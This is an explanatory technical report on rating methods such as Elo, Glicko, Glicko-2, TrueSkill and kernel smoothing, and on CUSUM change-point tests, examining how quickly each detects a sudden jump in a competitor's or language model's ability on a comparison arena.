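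The kernel's width, called its bandwidth, corresponds to the window length. Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out one result at a time, predicting that result from the others, and keeping the bandwidth that predicts best. Their main assumption is that no pair's win probability changes faster than some fixed rate. They prove that, under this assumption and with an even schedule of matches, the error shrinks with the cube root of the amount of data, compared with the square root for constant abilities. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data when abilities change, instead of four times.

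In a simulation of 50 teams over 50 dates, with each pair playing once per date, the method ranked teams an average of 2.3 places from their true rank, against 3.75 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. When the simulated win probabilities did not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the errors were 5.5 and 10.7 places. The ordinary fits used each date's results separately, so the experiment shows the benefit of borrowing data from nearby dates. It does not measure how much accuracy a single fit to all dates loses when abilities change.

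Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, take an unweighted average of each pair's win rate over a window around the date of interest. They then apply Rank Centrality, which models a walker who moves among the competitors, stepping from A to B with a probability proportional to how often B beats A. In the long run, the walker spends time at each competitor in proportion to its strength, which is its ability expressed as odds.

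Their analysis gives a formula for the best window width. Widening the window reduces the noise but brings in results from dates when the abilities were different. If the record has T evenly spaced dates, the best width is proportional to T^(2/3), and the error then falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), the same cube-root rate. If win probabilities can change eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as wide. If they never change, the best window is the whole record.

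A jump violates the assumption behind both methods. In the running example, the win rate rises by 14 percentage points between one comparison and the next. If that rise happens between two neighbouring dates, the conditions for Karlé and Tyagi's error bounds cannot hold for a window of any length. Zanetti also objects that their conditions limit the rate of change for every pair of players, whereas his own analysis of Elo limits only the expected movement of the abilities as a whole.

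Both methods show a sudden jump as a gradual rise. For a date shortly before the jump, the smoothed data already include some results from after it, so the estimate rises too early. At the jump, old and new results count about equally, so the estimate is about halfway up, however narrow the bandwidth. For today's rating, no later results exist, and smoothing becomes a weighted window with the same lag as any other. These methods are therefore better suited to reconstructing past ratings than to detecting a change as it happens. Bong and colleagues warn that their method may miss some changes in rank, especially small ones, although in their simulations the separate fits also missed real changes and produced many false ones.

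Both papers used the NFL seasons from 2011 to 2015, with 32 teams and 16 games each, and compared their results with FiveThirtyEight's Elo ratings. Bong and colleagues' end-of-season top ten shared between six and ten teams with the Elo top ten, which is reasonable agreement given that the Elo ratings also used margins of victory. Karlé and Tyagi report that their method's estimated strengths correlated better with Elo than the kernel method's did. They also report rank correlations close to zero for both methods, but at least one of these correlations must be wrong. In 2015 the kernel method and Elo had the same top ten, which rules out a correlation below about −0.01, yet Karlé and Tyagi give −0.084. In any case, agreement with another rating can't show which method follows a jump more closely.

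### How Elo and its rivals perform on real records

Tang and colleagues checked whether real records satisfy the assumptions of a pooled fit. They collected eight data sets, seven from games and sports and one with 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models.

Their main test splits each record at random into two halves. They fit ratings to the first half, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the second half twice, once in the ordinary way and once with the two players' first-half ratings as extra terms. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the ordinary fit already includes everything about the players that affects the results, so the extra terms can improve it only by chance. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

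The test rejected the Bradley-Terry model for six data sets, but not for the arena votes or for Hearthstone, a card game. When Tang and colleagues added terms that allow for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the test rejected the model for those two as well. The arena result was the weakest of the eight, with a p-value of 0.001.

A further test, which bears more directly on changes in ability, uses each player's Elo rating just before the game as the extra term. If abilities were fixed and the Bradley-Terry model held, these running ratings would add nothing. In the arena data they improved the fit by far more than chance would allow (p < 10^(−10)). Changing abilities would produce this result, but so would a change in the voters or their questions. The improvement is also small, at most about 0.1% of the average prediction loss. With more than a million votes, a test can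 detect departures from the model that hardly affect the ratings.

The evidence for uneven matchmaking is stronger. In seven of the eight data sets, strong competitors tended to meet other strong ones. The correlation between the two sides' ratings was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in chess and 0.37 in the arena. For chess, Tang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the games 100 times and recomputed the Elo ratings each time. The ratings from the true order were a clear outlier, so the order of the games matters. They present this as evidence about matchmaking, though players who improved or declined would produce the same result. They say little about changing skill itself, beyond remarking that head-to-head records, in tennis for example, can shift dramatically.

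They then compared how well several systems predict the next result. Each system's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.693. TrueSkill is a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Elo2k gives each player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles. The pairwise method keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players.

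| Data set | Games per competitor | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju (a board game) | 50 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | not given |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | not given |
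| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Simple ratings did well even though their assumptions were false. Tang and colleagues attribute this to most players having too few games to estimate the extra parameters that a richer system needs. In simulations with 1,000 players, Elo coped reasonably well when strengths changed, while Elo2k became much worse. The strengths in those simulations moved gradually, without jumps, from one set of win rates to another.

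These scores are a poor measure of how fast a rating follows a jump. A system that completely missed the jump in the running example would lose about 0.04 per comparison afterwards. Averaged over all 11,000 comparisons, that loss is less than 0.004, which is no larger than many of the gaps in the table.

The Elo ratings in this study also differ from those with a fixed K. Tang and colleagues let the step size shrink as the record grows. In their theoretical analysis it is √(N/t) in natural-log units, where N is the number of competitors and t the number of comparisons so far on the whole board. With 129 models, this corresponds to K = 20 after about 10,000 votes and K = 1.6 after 1.5 million. At K = 1.6, recovering 90% of a jump takes about 1,000 of the model's own comparisons. (The experiments used a tuned version of the same schedule.)

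Tang and colleagues show that, with this schedule, Elo's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed set of ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T), where T is the total number of comparisons. The bound holds even if abilities change and the Bradley-Terry model is false. But the best fixed set, chosen using the whole record, is essentially the pooled fit. The bound therefore guarantees only that Elo predicts almost as well on average as the pooled fit, which itself predicts poorly after a jump.

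In the simulations, systems that predicted well also tended to put pairs of players in the right order. Tang and colleagues prove that if competitors meet at random, a pooled fit with unlimited data ranks them by their average win rate over the record. That order is usually sensible when abilities are constant, but after a jump it favours models that were good for longer over models that are better now. In the running example, a steady rival of ability 1020 would still rank above the improved model after 1,000 new comparisons, although the improved model would beat it 61% of the time.

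## Rating systems that allow ability to change

Every rating method assumes something about how ability changes over time, even if its designer never stated the assumption. A pooled fit assumes that ability is constant. Elo's treatment of change over time is essentially a by-product of its update rule, according to *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019). The designers of several later systems first specified how they assumed ability changes, then worked out how far each result should shift the rating.

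### Glicko

The statistician Mark Glickman devised Glicko in the mid-1990s. It gives each competitor a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard error of the rating. ICCF, the federation for correspondence chess, uses an extension of Glicko. ICCF (2025) explains that a win over someone with only a few rated games is weak evidence of the winner's ability, because the opponent's own ability is uncertain, so it should raise the winner's rating less than a win over someone with a well-established rating.

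Glicko processes results in batches called rating periods. It assumes that ability is constant within a period and takes a random step between periods, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of c points. Before each period, the uncertainty therefore grows:

RD² → RD² + c²

There is a ceiling, usually 350 points. The period's results then shrink the uncertainty and move the rating:

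1/RD'² = 1/RD² + 1/d²

new rating = old rating + (RD'²/s) × Σ g × (result − expected result)

Here 1/d² measures how much information the results contain. An even comparison with a precisely rated opponent adds 1/(4s²), which also gives the 347/√n standard error of a Bradley-Terry fit. The factor g is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the opponent's RD grows. The expected result also accounts for the opponent's RD.

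Glickman's standard example, which Rust Digger's *simple glicko* reproduces in program code, has a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 and three games in the period:

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | Expected result | g | g × (result − expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | win | 0.64 | 0.996 | +0.36 |
| 1550 | 100 | loss | 0.43 | 0.953 | −0.41 |
| 1700 | 300 | loss | 0.30 | 0.724 | −0.22 |

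The last column adds up to −0.27. The three games reduce the RD from 200 to 151, so the multiplier RD'²/s, which corresponds to K in Elo, is about 132, and the rating falls by 36 points to 1464. For a player with an RD of 50, the same three results would have given a multiplier of about 14 and a loss of about 4 points.

### Why a well-tested competitor reacts slowly

If c is zero, every comparison adds information and nothing removes it, so the RD keeps falling. After n comparisons between evenly matched models, the multiplier is about 695/n, or 0.07 after 10,000 comparisons. This decline gives every result the same final weight, so Glicko without c is a pooled fit, calculated as the results come in.

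*Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (Hua, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tabulates this decline for a system closely related to Glicko that updates after every match. For a player who starts with an RD of 200 and meets opponents with the same RD, the multiplier falls from 138.5 at the first match to 23 after 25 matches, 6.6 after 100 and 1.4 after 500. They note that a typical K in Elo is 32, and that over 100 players in their tennis data had played more than 250 matches, some of them more than 500.

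With a positive c, the RD settles at the level where its growth between periods equals its shrinkage within them. If each comparison is its own period, the multiplier settles at about 2c. An Elo rating with K = 20 therefore behaves like a Glicko rating whose designer expects ability to change randomly by about 10 points between comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, the typical change is about 100 points.

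In practice c applies to a stretch of time, and the outcome depends on how many comparisons fall within it. The documentation of a widely used implementation, R Documentation's *glicko*, gives a default of c = 15, roughly optimised for chess. With equal opponents whose ratings are precise, that value gives:

| Comparisons per period | RD after each update | Share of a gap closed per period | Periods to recover 90% | Comparisons to recover 90% |
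|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 9% | 24 | 120 |
| 100 | 21 | 35% | 6 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 72% | 2 | 2,000 |

When a model is tested more often, its rating takes more comparisons to reflect a change in ability, but less time. A model that receives 38 votes an hour, like Gemini 4 Argon, gets about 6,400 a week. With weekly periods and c = 15, Glicko would show 93% of a jump at the first update that included a full week of results from after the jump, while a pooled fit would take months to show as much.

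That speed depends almost entirely on c. If c were 1 point a week, the same model would need about ten weeks. Tuning c on an arena's whole record would probably give a small value, because most entries refer to models that don't change, as do most of those in the log that Chen and colleagues sorted.

A small c can also be the best choice on average for a model that jumps. In the running example, one 100-point jump in 11,000 comparisons has the same average squared movement as a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The corresponding multiplier is about 1.9, close to the K of 2.2 that matches the best window of 630 comparisons. With that multiplier, recovering 90% of the jump takes about 840 comparisons. A 100-point step is practically impossible under a normal distribution with that standard deviation, so Glicko at first treats the extra wins as luck.

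### Letting the variance change

Glicko is a state-space model, which means it treats ability as a hidden quantity that changes over time and is observed only through noisy results. In *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, Glickman (2001) objected that the usual state-space models for paired comparisons fix the variance of these changes and so don't account for sudden changes in ability. His example was cognitive ability in human development, which can change abruptly. He instead let the variance itself rise and fall at random, a method borrowed from models of price movements in finance. Ability can then stay nearly constant for a long time and later change by a large amount.

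Glickman derived an approximate updating procedure for large populations and applied the model to National Football League and chess results. In slides from 2025, Yurko extends the idea to American college football, where a 2021 rule change made it easier for players to switch teams. The variance entering a season can depend on how many transfers a team has taken in, so it can increase before the team has played a game. For a language model, the variance could similarly be increased when an update is announced, but a silent change would have to be detected from the results.

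*The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) describes Glicko-2, which allows for sudden surges in skill. When results are inconsistent with a player's rating, the rating changes more than usual, and a series of such results also raises the rating's uncertainty.

Each player has a third number, the volatility w, which replaces the fixed c. After each period the system computes D, the distance between the current rating and the rating that the period's results alone would suggest. It compares D² with S, the value of D² to be expected if the current RD and volatility are right. The new volatility w' satisfies

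ln(w'²/w²) = (h²/2) × (w'²/S) × (D²/S − 1)

The constant h, usually between 0.3 and 1.2, limits how fast volatility can change. Volatility rises if the surprise is larger than expected and falls if it is smaller. The ratio w'²/S damps the whole adjustment, and the damping is stronger when a period contains few comparisons because S is then large.

### The 100-point jump in Glicko-2

To run the jump through Glicko-2, let the volatility start at its usual initial value of 0.06, which is 10.4 points per period, and let h be 0.5. The opponents are precisely rated at 1000, the model's RD has settled, and it wins 64% of its comparisons in every period after the jump. A 64% score by itself suggests a rating about 97 points higher. (The figure is slightly below 100 because the formula uses a straight-line approximation.) The first update then gives:

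| Comparisons per period | Usual size of the surprise, √S (points) | Volatility after one period (points) | New rating | New rating if volatility were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95 | 10.4 | 1011 | 1011 |
| 100 | 40 | 10.6 | 1025 | 1025 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 19.7 | 1077 | 1058 |

With 15 comparisons per period, a surprise of 97 points is ordinary, so the volatility hardly changes. Even winning all 15 would raise the volatility by only about 1%. The rating needs a little over 300 comparisons to recover 90% of the jump, about as many as it would with constant volatility. With 100 comparisons per period, it needs about 800.

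With 1,000 comparisons per period, the mechanism makes a real difference. The surprise is more than five times its usual size, the volatility nearly doubles, and the rating reaches 1095 after the second period, compared with only 1082 under fixed volatility.

The higher volatility that speeds up the response also raises the noise in the rating of a model that has stopped changing, from about 7 points to about 9. The volatility then falls by less than 3% per period, so the extra noise lasts for dozens of periods after the jump.

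Period length also affects whether volatility can rise. The documentation of the software library *glicko two* quotes Glickman's advice that players should average at least 10 to 15 games per period. It also notes that Lichess, an online chess site, updates ratings after every game. But one result against an equal opponent is never surprising enough to raise the volatility. A win or a loss implies a rating 347 points from the current one, and the system already allows for a difference of at least 347 points after a single even game. If ratings were updated after every comparison, a model could beat twenty equal opponents in a row without any increase in volatility, because each volatility calculation uses only the results from one period. A discussion on Lichess likewise links the intended behaviour, in which upsets raise volatility, to rating games in batches.

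### A cruder rule with a larger effect

Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, describes a simpler version that he entered in a chess forecasting contest. The system rates each month's games once and checks whether the player scored significantly more than expected, meaning more than 1.96 standard errors above. If so, it enlarges the player's RD and rates the month again. The new RD is

RD × (1 + 0.201 × (z − 1.96)) + 17.5

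where z is the excess in standard errors. Glickman tuned these constants on the contest's games. The tuned system also adds about as much uncertainty each month as a c of 18 points would.

His example includes a fictitious player H, rated 2075 with an RD of 120, who scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated nearly 200 points higher. Based on the ratings at the start of the month, H's expected score is about 1.6 and z is about 3.7. Glickman's table lists a boosted RD of 153, although the formula gives about 179 for that z. H ends the month at 2330, compared with 2265 without the boost.

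In the running example, with 100 comparisons per period and c = 15, the average z in the first period after the jump is 2.8. The boost raises the model's RD from 25 to 47, so the rating rises by about 63 points instead of 34. About 83% of periods with a 64% win rate would trigger the boost, compared with about 3% of periods with no change in ability. With 15 comparisons per period, only 15% of periods at the new ability level would trigger it.

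The rule boosts players who suddenly improve but not those who suddenly get worse. This suits chess, where Glickman was concerned about improving players with low RDs. On an arena, the rule would miss a provider's unannounced switch to a cheaper, weaker model.

### TrueSkill and variance floors

Microsoft developed TrueSkill for its Xbox Live gaming service, where many games involve teams or more than two players. Like Glicko, it keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player, but it models a player's performance as normally distributed around their skill. Before each game or time step, it adds the square of its dynamics parameter, which corresponds to Glicko's c, to the variance. This stops the uncertainty from shrinking to zero. When every game is its own time step, the resulting step size on the Elo scale is again about twice the parameter.

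Hua and colleagues prevent the shrinkage more directly, with a floor under the RD. Their system also reduces the RD by only a fraction of what the mathematics for constant abilities would justify. They tuned several versions on 20,437 men's professional tennis matches from 2010 to 2017 and then predicted the winners of 5,100 matches from 2018 and 2019:

| Version | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
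| RD shrinks without limit | 61.99% |
| Constant RD, close to Elo with K = 33 | 63.38% |
| RD shrinks fully, floor of 75 | 63.65% |
| RD shrinks at a fifth of the full rate, floor of 80 | 63.87% |

Letting the rating deviation (RD) shrink without limit gave about 71 fewer correct predictions than keeping it constant, which is good evidence that long-established ratings can become too slow to change. The best version made only about 25 more correct predictions than a constant RD. Once a player's RD reaches the floor of 80, the system is in effect Elo with K = 33, so it recovers 90% of a jump in about 48 matches and its ratings have about 54 points of noise.

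When Hua and colleagues gave players separate ratings for clay, grass and hard courts, the benefit of updating the RD was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that much of the uncertainty about a player comes from the surface. A rating can therefore appear to need faster updates when conditions vary but ability is steady. Hua and colleagues also cite 2021 work by Martin Ingram that found Glicko no better than standard Elo at predicting tennis.

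Score-driven ratings can be updated from any kind of outcome, including points margins and complete rankings. In *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (Holý and Černý, 2026), the update is K times the score, which in statistics means the gradient of the log-likelihood. For wins and losses with a logistic curve, this is ordinary Elo. With a points margin, the update is proportional to the actual margin minus the expected one, so a heavy win moves a rating further than a narrow one. This can speed up the response to a jump in ability if margins contain information that wins and losses miss.

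Holý and Černý show that such ratings tend to move back toward the true skills, but K is still fixed, so the trade-off between speed and noise remains. They also reject statistical models in which skill returns to a player's long-term average as unfair for ratings. That assumption would also be wrong for a model that has permanently improved, because it would keep pulling the rating back toward the old level.

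### Simulated players with a sudden jump

Yuksel (2024), in *Skill-Based Matchmaking for Competitive Two-Player Games*, ran Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on simulated players whose true rating was known. One test followed a new player through 1,000 games, with a sudden increase in true rating along the way. In others the true rating was fixed, rose steadily, or dropped for a while because the player was losing on purpose. Yuksel was comparing these systems with a rating method of his own, and he ran each of them with two settings:

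| System | Setting | Response to changes in true rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | K = 24 | visibly slower than the other methods in some tests |
| Elo | K = 40 | faster, but noisier |
| Glicko | no growth in RD | fails to respond properly |
| Glicko | c = 6 per game | responds, but with much more noise |
| TrueSkill | dynamics parameter 5 | adjusts faster than with 0 |
| TrueSkill | dynamics parameter 0 | excellent for a fixed rating, too slow after a change |

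The two settings with no added uncertainty failed as the formulas predict. Whether the uncertainty could grow mattered more than the choice between Glicko and TrueSkill. In the first setting, Glicko's uncertainty did not grow because Yuksel assumed that no time passed between games, and Glicko increases uncertainty according to elapsed time. A language model can change between two votes a second apart, so elapsed time is a poor measure of how much its ability may have changed.

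Yuksel also rated a whole population over 10,000 rounds of games, varying Elo's K from 8 to 48, Glicko's c from 0 to 30 and the TrueSkill parameter from 0 to 10. In almost every case, the average error fell at first and later rose. The only exceptions were Glicko with c = 0 and TrueSkill with a parameter of 0, which were also the settings that could not follow an abrupt change in ability.

The matchmaking probably contributed to the later rise. When players meet only others of similar strength, errors in the rating gap between the strongest and weakest players are slow to correct, as in any league whose groups seldom meet. A system that keeps updating ratings also keeps adding noise to that gap.

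### Revising past ratings

Glicko and TrueSkill estimate a player's current ability from results to date. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) also uses later results to estimate a player's ability on an earlier date. For example, if A beats B, and B later proves very strong by repeatedly beating a strong player C, then A's win is stronger evidence of A's ability than it first seemed. Ordinary TrueSkill cannot go back and correct A's rating. The extension passes information forward and backward through the years until the estimates stop changing.

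Rod Edwards's Edo ratings for nineteenth-century chess also let a player's ability change over time. They treat the same player in different years as different competitors and link them with imaginary games that all end in draws, which pull the ratings for neighbouring years closer together. Suppose a model's ability jumps from 1000 to 1100, with 100 comparisons before the jump and 100 after it, all against steady opponents rated 1000. With 50 imaginary draws between the two versions of the model, the fit would rate them at about 1025 and 1075. More draws would shrink the fitted jump further.

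Rémi Coulom's Whole-History Rating extends the Bradley-Terry model to players whose strength varies over time. It assumes that ability follows a random walk and finds the most probable path for every player given the complete record of games.

Dangauthier and colleagues fitted their model to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006 by about 206,000 players. Letting skill change each year with a standard deviation of 60 points on TrueSkill's scale explained the data better than holding skill constant or rating each year independently. Near an even match, those 60 points are equivalent to about 23 points on the usual Elo scale. A jump of 100 Elo points in one year would be more than four standard deviations, so the fitted curve would spread it over several years.

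Their curves show wide uncertainty at both ends of a career, where results exist on only one side. Bobby Fischer stopped playing in 1972, and the uncertainty in his rating grew until it began to shrink as his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky approached, because the rematch also informed the estimates for the years just before it.

In the running example, the live rating from a random-walk model tuned to match Elo with K = 20 passes the halfway point about 24 comparisons after the jump and has 42 points of noise. Once plenty of later results exist, the revised curve passes the halfway point at the jump itself, so an analyst can date the jump from the middle of the rise. The noise also falls to about 30 points, because the revised rating at each point in time uses results from both before and after it.

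As with the kernel methods, revision does not help on the day of the jump. When the opponents' strengths are known, the newest point on the revised curve equals the live rating. The revised estimate for the moment of the jump takes about 40 further comparisons to get 90% of the way to its final value, so an operator who wants an answer the same day has to work from the first few results after the change.

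## Testing for a jump and how many comparisons it takes

Estimating a model's ability is a different problem from deciding whether that ability has changed. In the running example, an Elo rating with K = 20 recovers 90% of the 100-point jump, reaching 1090, after about 85 comparisons. But a rating of 1090 is weak evidence of improvement, because an unchanged model would reach it by luck about once every 600 comparisons, or every 16 hours at 38 votes an hour. A change-point test measures the evidence for a change and raises an alarm only when that evidence is strong enough.

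### A running sum of evidence

The standard test for results that arrive one at a time is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The operator chooses two win rates to tell apart, here 50% for the old ability and 64% for the new. Each result gets a log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability at the new ability to its probability at the old one. A win counts ln(0.64/0.50) = +0.247 and a loss counts ln(0.36/0.50) = −0.329.

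The operator adds up these values and resets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log-likelihood ratio)

| Comparison | Result | Log-likelihood ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | +0.247 | 0.247 |
| 2 | win | +0.247 | 0.494 |
| 3 | loss | −0.329 | 0.165 |
| 4 | loss | −0.329 | 0 (reset from −0.164) |
| 5 | win | +0.247 | 0.247 |

The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a fixed level, h. With h = 6, a model that won every comparison would trigger the alarm at its 25th win.

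Before the jump, the sum falls by an average of 0.041 per comparison, so the reset keeps it near zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of 0.040. Without the reset, 10,000 comparisons at the old ability would lower the sum to about −409, and the improved model would need about 10,300 new comparisons to bring it back to zero. A pooled fit is similarly slow, needing about as many new comparisons to show half the jump.

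### Detection delay and false-alarm interval

The detection delay is the number of comparisons between the jump and the alarm. The false-alarm interval is the average number of comparisons between alarms when nothing has changed. A higher alarm level lengthens both. Even if the model never changes, a CUSUM will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, so operators limit the rate of false alarms rather than their probability, as *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) explains.

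No test with a given false-alarm interval has the shortest average delay for every possible date of the change, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Lorden therefore compared tests by their worst-case delay, and in 1971 he showed that CUSUM comes close to the minimum when false alarms are rare. Moustakides strengthened this result in 1986 by proving that no test with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, according to *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012).

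The delay depends mainly on how much information each comparison carries. If p₀ is the old win rate and p₁ the new one, the information per comparison is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

This is the average amount that the sum gains per comparison after the jump. Treating the sum as a continuous random motion gives two formulas:

false-alarm interval ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/I

detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h))/I

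The false-alarm interval grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion. For one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, the formulas give:

| Jump (points) | New win rate | I | Alarm level h | Delay (comparisons) | Time at 38 votes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 0.0017 | 3.0 | 1,250 | 33 hours |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.010 | 4.7 | 360 | 9.5 hours |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.040 | 6.0 | 126 | 3.3 hours |
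| 200 | 76.0% | 0.142 | 7.3 | 44 | 1.2 hours |

Real sums move in steps, so they overshoot the alarm level slightly. Allowing for this lowers the required level to about 5.8 for the 100-point jump and 6.9 for the 200-point jump, but changes the delays by only about one comparison.

Halving a jump cuts the information per comparison to about a quarter, so a 20-point jump takes ten times as long to detect as a 100-point one. The delay also varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 67 comparisons for the 100-point jump.

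The table gives average delays for the worst case, when the jump comes while the sum is at zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) notes that the expected delay is longest when the change comes at the start of monitoring, before the sum has had a chance to rise. If the jump comes at a random moment, the sum is usually a little above zero, and the average delay for the 100-point jump is about 113 comparisons.

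For a popular model that gets 38 votes an hour, one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons is a lot, because it means one every 11 days. If the model changes once a year, about 33 of every 34 alarms will be false. Cutting false alarms to one a year raises the delay in detecting a 100-point jump from 126 comparisons to about 214, or from 3.3 hours to 5.6. Most operators should probably accept the longer delay to get fewer false alarms.

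### What the operator doesn't know

These delays apply when the operator knows the earlier win rate, has correctly guessed the size of the jump, and has opponents evenly matched with the model.

A rating based on 1,000 earlier comparisons has a standard error of about 11 points. If the rating is one standard error too low, the model wins 51.6% of its comparisons instead of the 50% the test assumes, and false alarms occur roughly every 4,000 comparisons instead of every 10,000. A rating that is one standard error too high makes false alarms much rarer, but real jumps take longer to detect.

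Höhle (2010), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Categorical Time Series*, measured this effect for a CUSUM that monitored the ages of one doctor's chickenpox patients. The baseline came from 24 months of data, and the nominal chance of a false alarm in the following 18 months was 5.8%. When Höhle simulated new baseline data and repeated the calculation, the 95% interval for that chance was 1.3% to 7.0%.

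The assumed size of the jump determines how much each win or loss changes the sum. A sum tuned to a 100-point jump rises on average only if the true jump is more than about 50 points. If the jump is smaller than that, the sum falls on average and triggers an alarm only after a lucky streak.

| True jump (points) | Delay if tuned to 100 points | Delay if tuned to the true jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,100 | 1,250 |
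| 50 | 440 | 360 |
| 100 | 126 | 126 |
| 200 | 53 | 44 |

Guessing twice the true jump size adds about 20% to the delay, so a rough guess is good enough unless the jump is very small. An operator can also run several sums at once. If three sums tuned to 20, 50 and 100 points share the same allowance for false alarms, each needs a false-alarm interval of 30,000 comparisons. The delay rises to about 153 comparisons for a 100-point jump but falls to about 1,800 for a 20-point one. Detecting an unannounced switch to a weaker model requires sums for drops as well. For a 100-point jump, doubling the number of sums adds about 17 comparisons to the delay.

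Ties lengthen the delay too. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, more than a third of comparisons had no winner. If the operator discards these, collecting 126 decisive results takes about 196 comparisons.

### Monitoring a football team

A test for a jump can also use ties. Höhle built a CUSUM on an existing extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three outcomes (home win, draw, away win). His example used six clubs in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league. He estimated their strengths from the seasons before 1990 and watched for a drop of 0.5 log-odds, or about 87 Elo points, in Bayern Munich's strength. Such a drop would have reduced Bayern's chance of beating VfB Stuttgart at home from 74% to 64%.

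To choose the alarm level h, Höhle divided the range from zero to h into 25 bands and computed the probability of moving from each band to every other in one season. Calculating the average time to an alarm from these probabilities is much faster than simulating it. With h = 2.681, false alarms would occur about once in 100 seasons. The sum never reached that level between 1990 and 2009.

The lack of an alarm is only weak evidence against brief declines, because Bayern played just ten matches a season against the other five clubs, and the delay formula implies that an 87-point drop would take eight or nine seasons to detect. The baseline is also doubtful because it assumes constant strength before 1990, although Höhle's own curves show Bayern weakening around 1976 to 1980, after Franz Beckenbauer left.

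The public R package `surveillance` implements the method in its *CUSUM detector for time-varying categorical time series*. The detector covers Bradley-Terry models and resets the sum to zero after each alarm, so monitoring continues.

### An Elo rating with an alarm limit

An Elo rating can serve as a change-point test if the operator adds a limit and raises an alarm when the rating crosses it. Engineers call this kind of chart an exponentially weighted moving average chart and use it to monitor factory output. For one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, approximate calculations give these limits and delays for the running example:

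| K | Alarm limit (points above the old rating) | Delay for a 100-point jump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 125 |
| 20 | 140 | 130 |
| 32 | 180 | 160 |

With K = 4 or K = 20, the Elo alarm is about as fast as CUSUM if the rating was correct when the jump occurred. If bad luck had pushed the rating below 1000 before the jump, the delay would be longer, because Elo has no equivalent of CUSUM's reset at zero.

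The alarm limits show how much estimating a model's ability differs from detecting a jump in it. With K = 20, the limit is 1140, which is 40 points above the model's new ability. The rating gets close to 1100 fairly quickly, but it crosses the limit only after a lucky streak. A lower limit would produce too many false alarms because the rating is so noisy at K = 20. With K = 4, the rating rises much more slowly, but a limit of 1050 is high enough because luck rarely raises an unchanged model's rating that far.

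A slow rating can therefore detect a jump well even though it estimates current ability poorly. When the alarm goes off, the K = 4 rating is still about 50 points too low. A sensible operator would use the alarm to decide that the model has changed, then estimate its new ability from the results since the jump.

A pooled fit with a long record makes a bad detector, because it has barely moved by the time CUSUM raises the alarm.

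### Dating jumps in a finished record

CUSUM monitors incoming comparisons for the next jump. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) developed a method for estimating how many jumps a complete record contains and when they happened. They assume that all abilities stay constant between abrupt changes, and that any number of competitors can change at the same moment.

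The method divides the record into segments and fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each. More segments always fit the record better, so each one carries a penalty, and the method looks for the division that minimises

Σ (negative log-likelihood of the segment) + γ × (number of segments)

The penalty γ determines how much a new segment must improve the fit to be worth adding. Li and colleagues choose γ by fitting the model to the odd-numbered comparisons and checking its predictions on the even-numbered ones. Dynamic programming finds the best division without trying every combination of dates. A second step re-estimates each date using only the data around it.

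They prove that the method finds the right number of changes with high probability, and dates them accurately, if the changes are large and far enough apart. When every pair is equally likely to meet, their condition is

Δ × κ² ≥ C × M × n² × ln(Tn)/p⁴

Δ is the smallest number of comparisons between changes, M is the number of changes, n is the number of competitors and T is the length of the record. p is a lower bound on any competitor's chance of winning a comparison, and C is a factor that must keep growing with T, however slowly. The size of a change, κ, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the abilities, in log-odds. The condition uses the smallest κ.

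If every ability moves half as far, the changes must be four times as far apart. Doubling the number of competitors, n, also makes the required spacing at least four times as long. Li and colleagues argue that the n² factor is close to unavoidable, because even testing whether two batches of results come from the same abilities takes on the order of n² samples.

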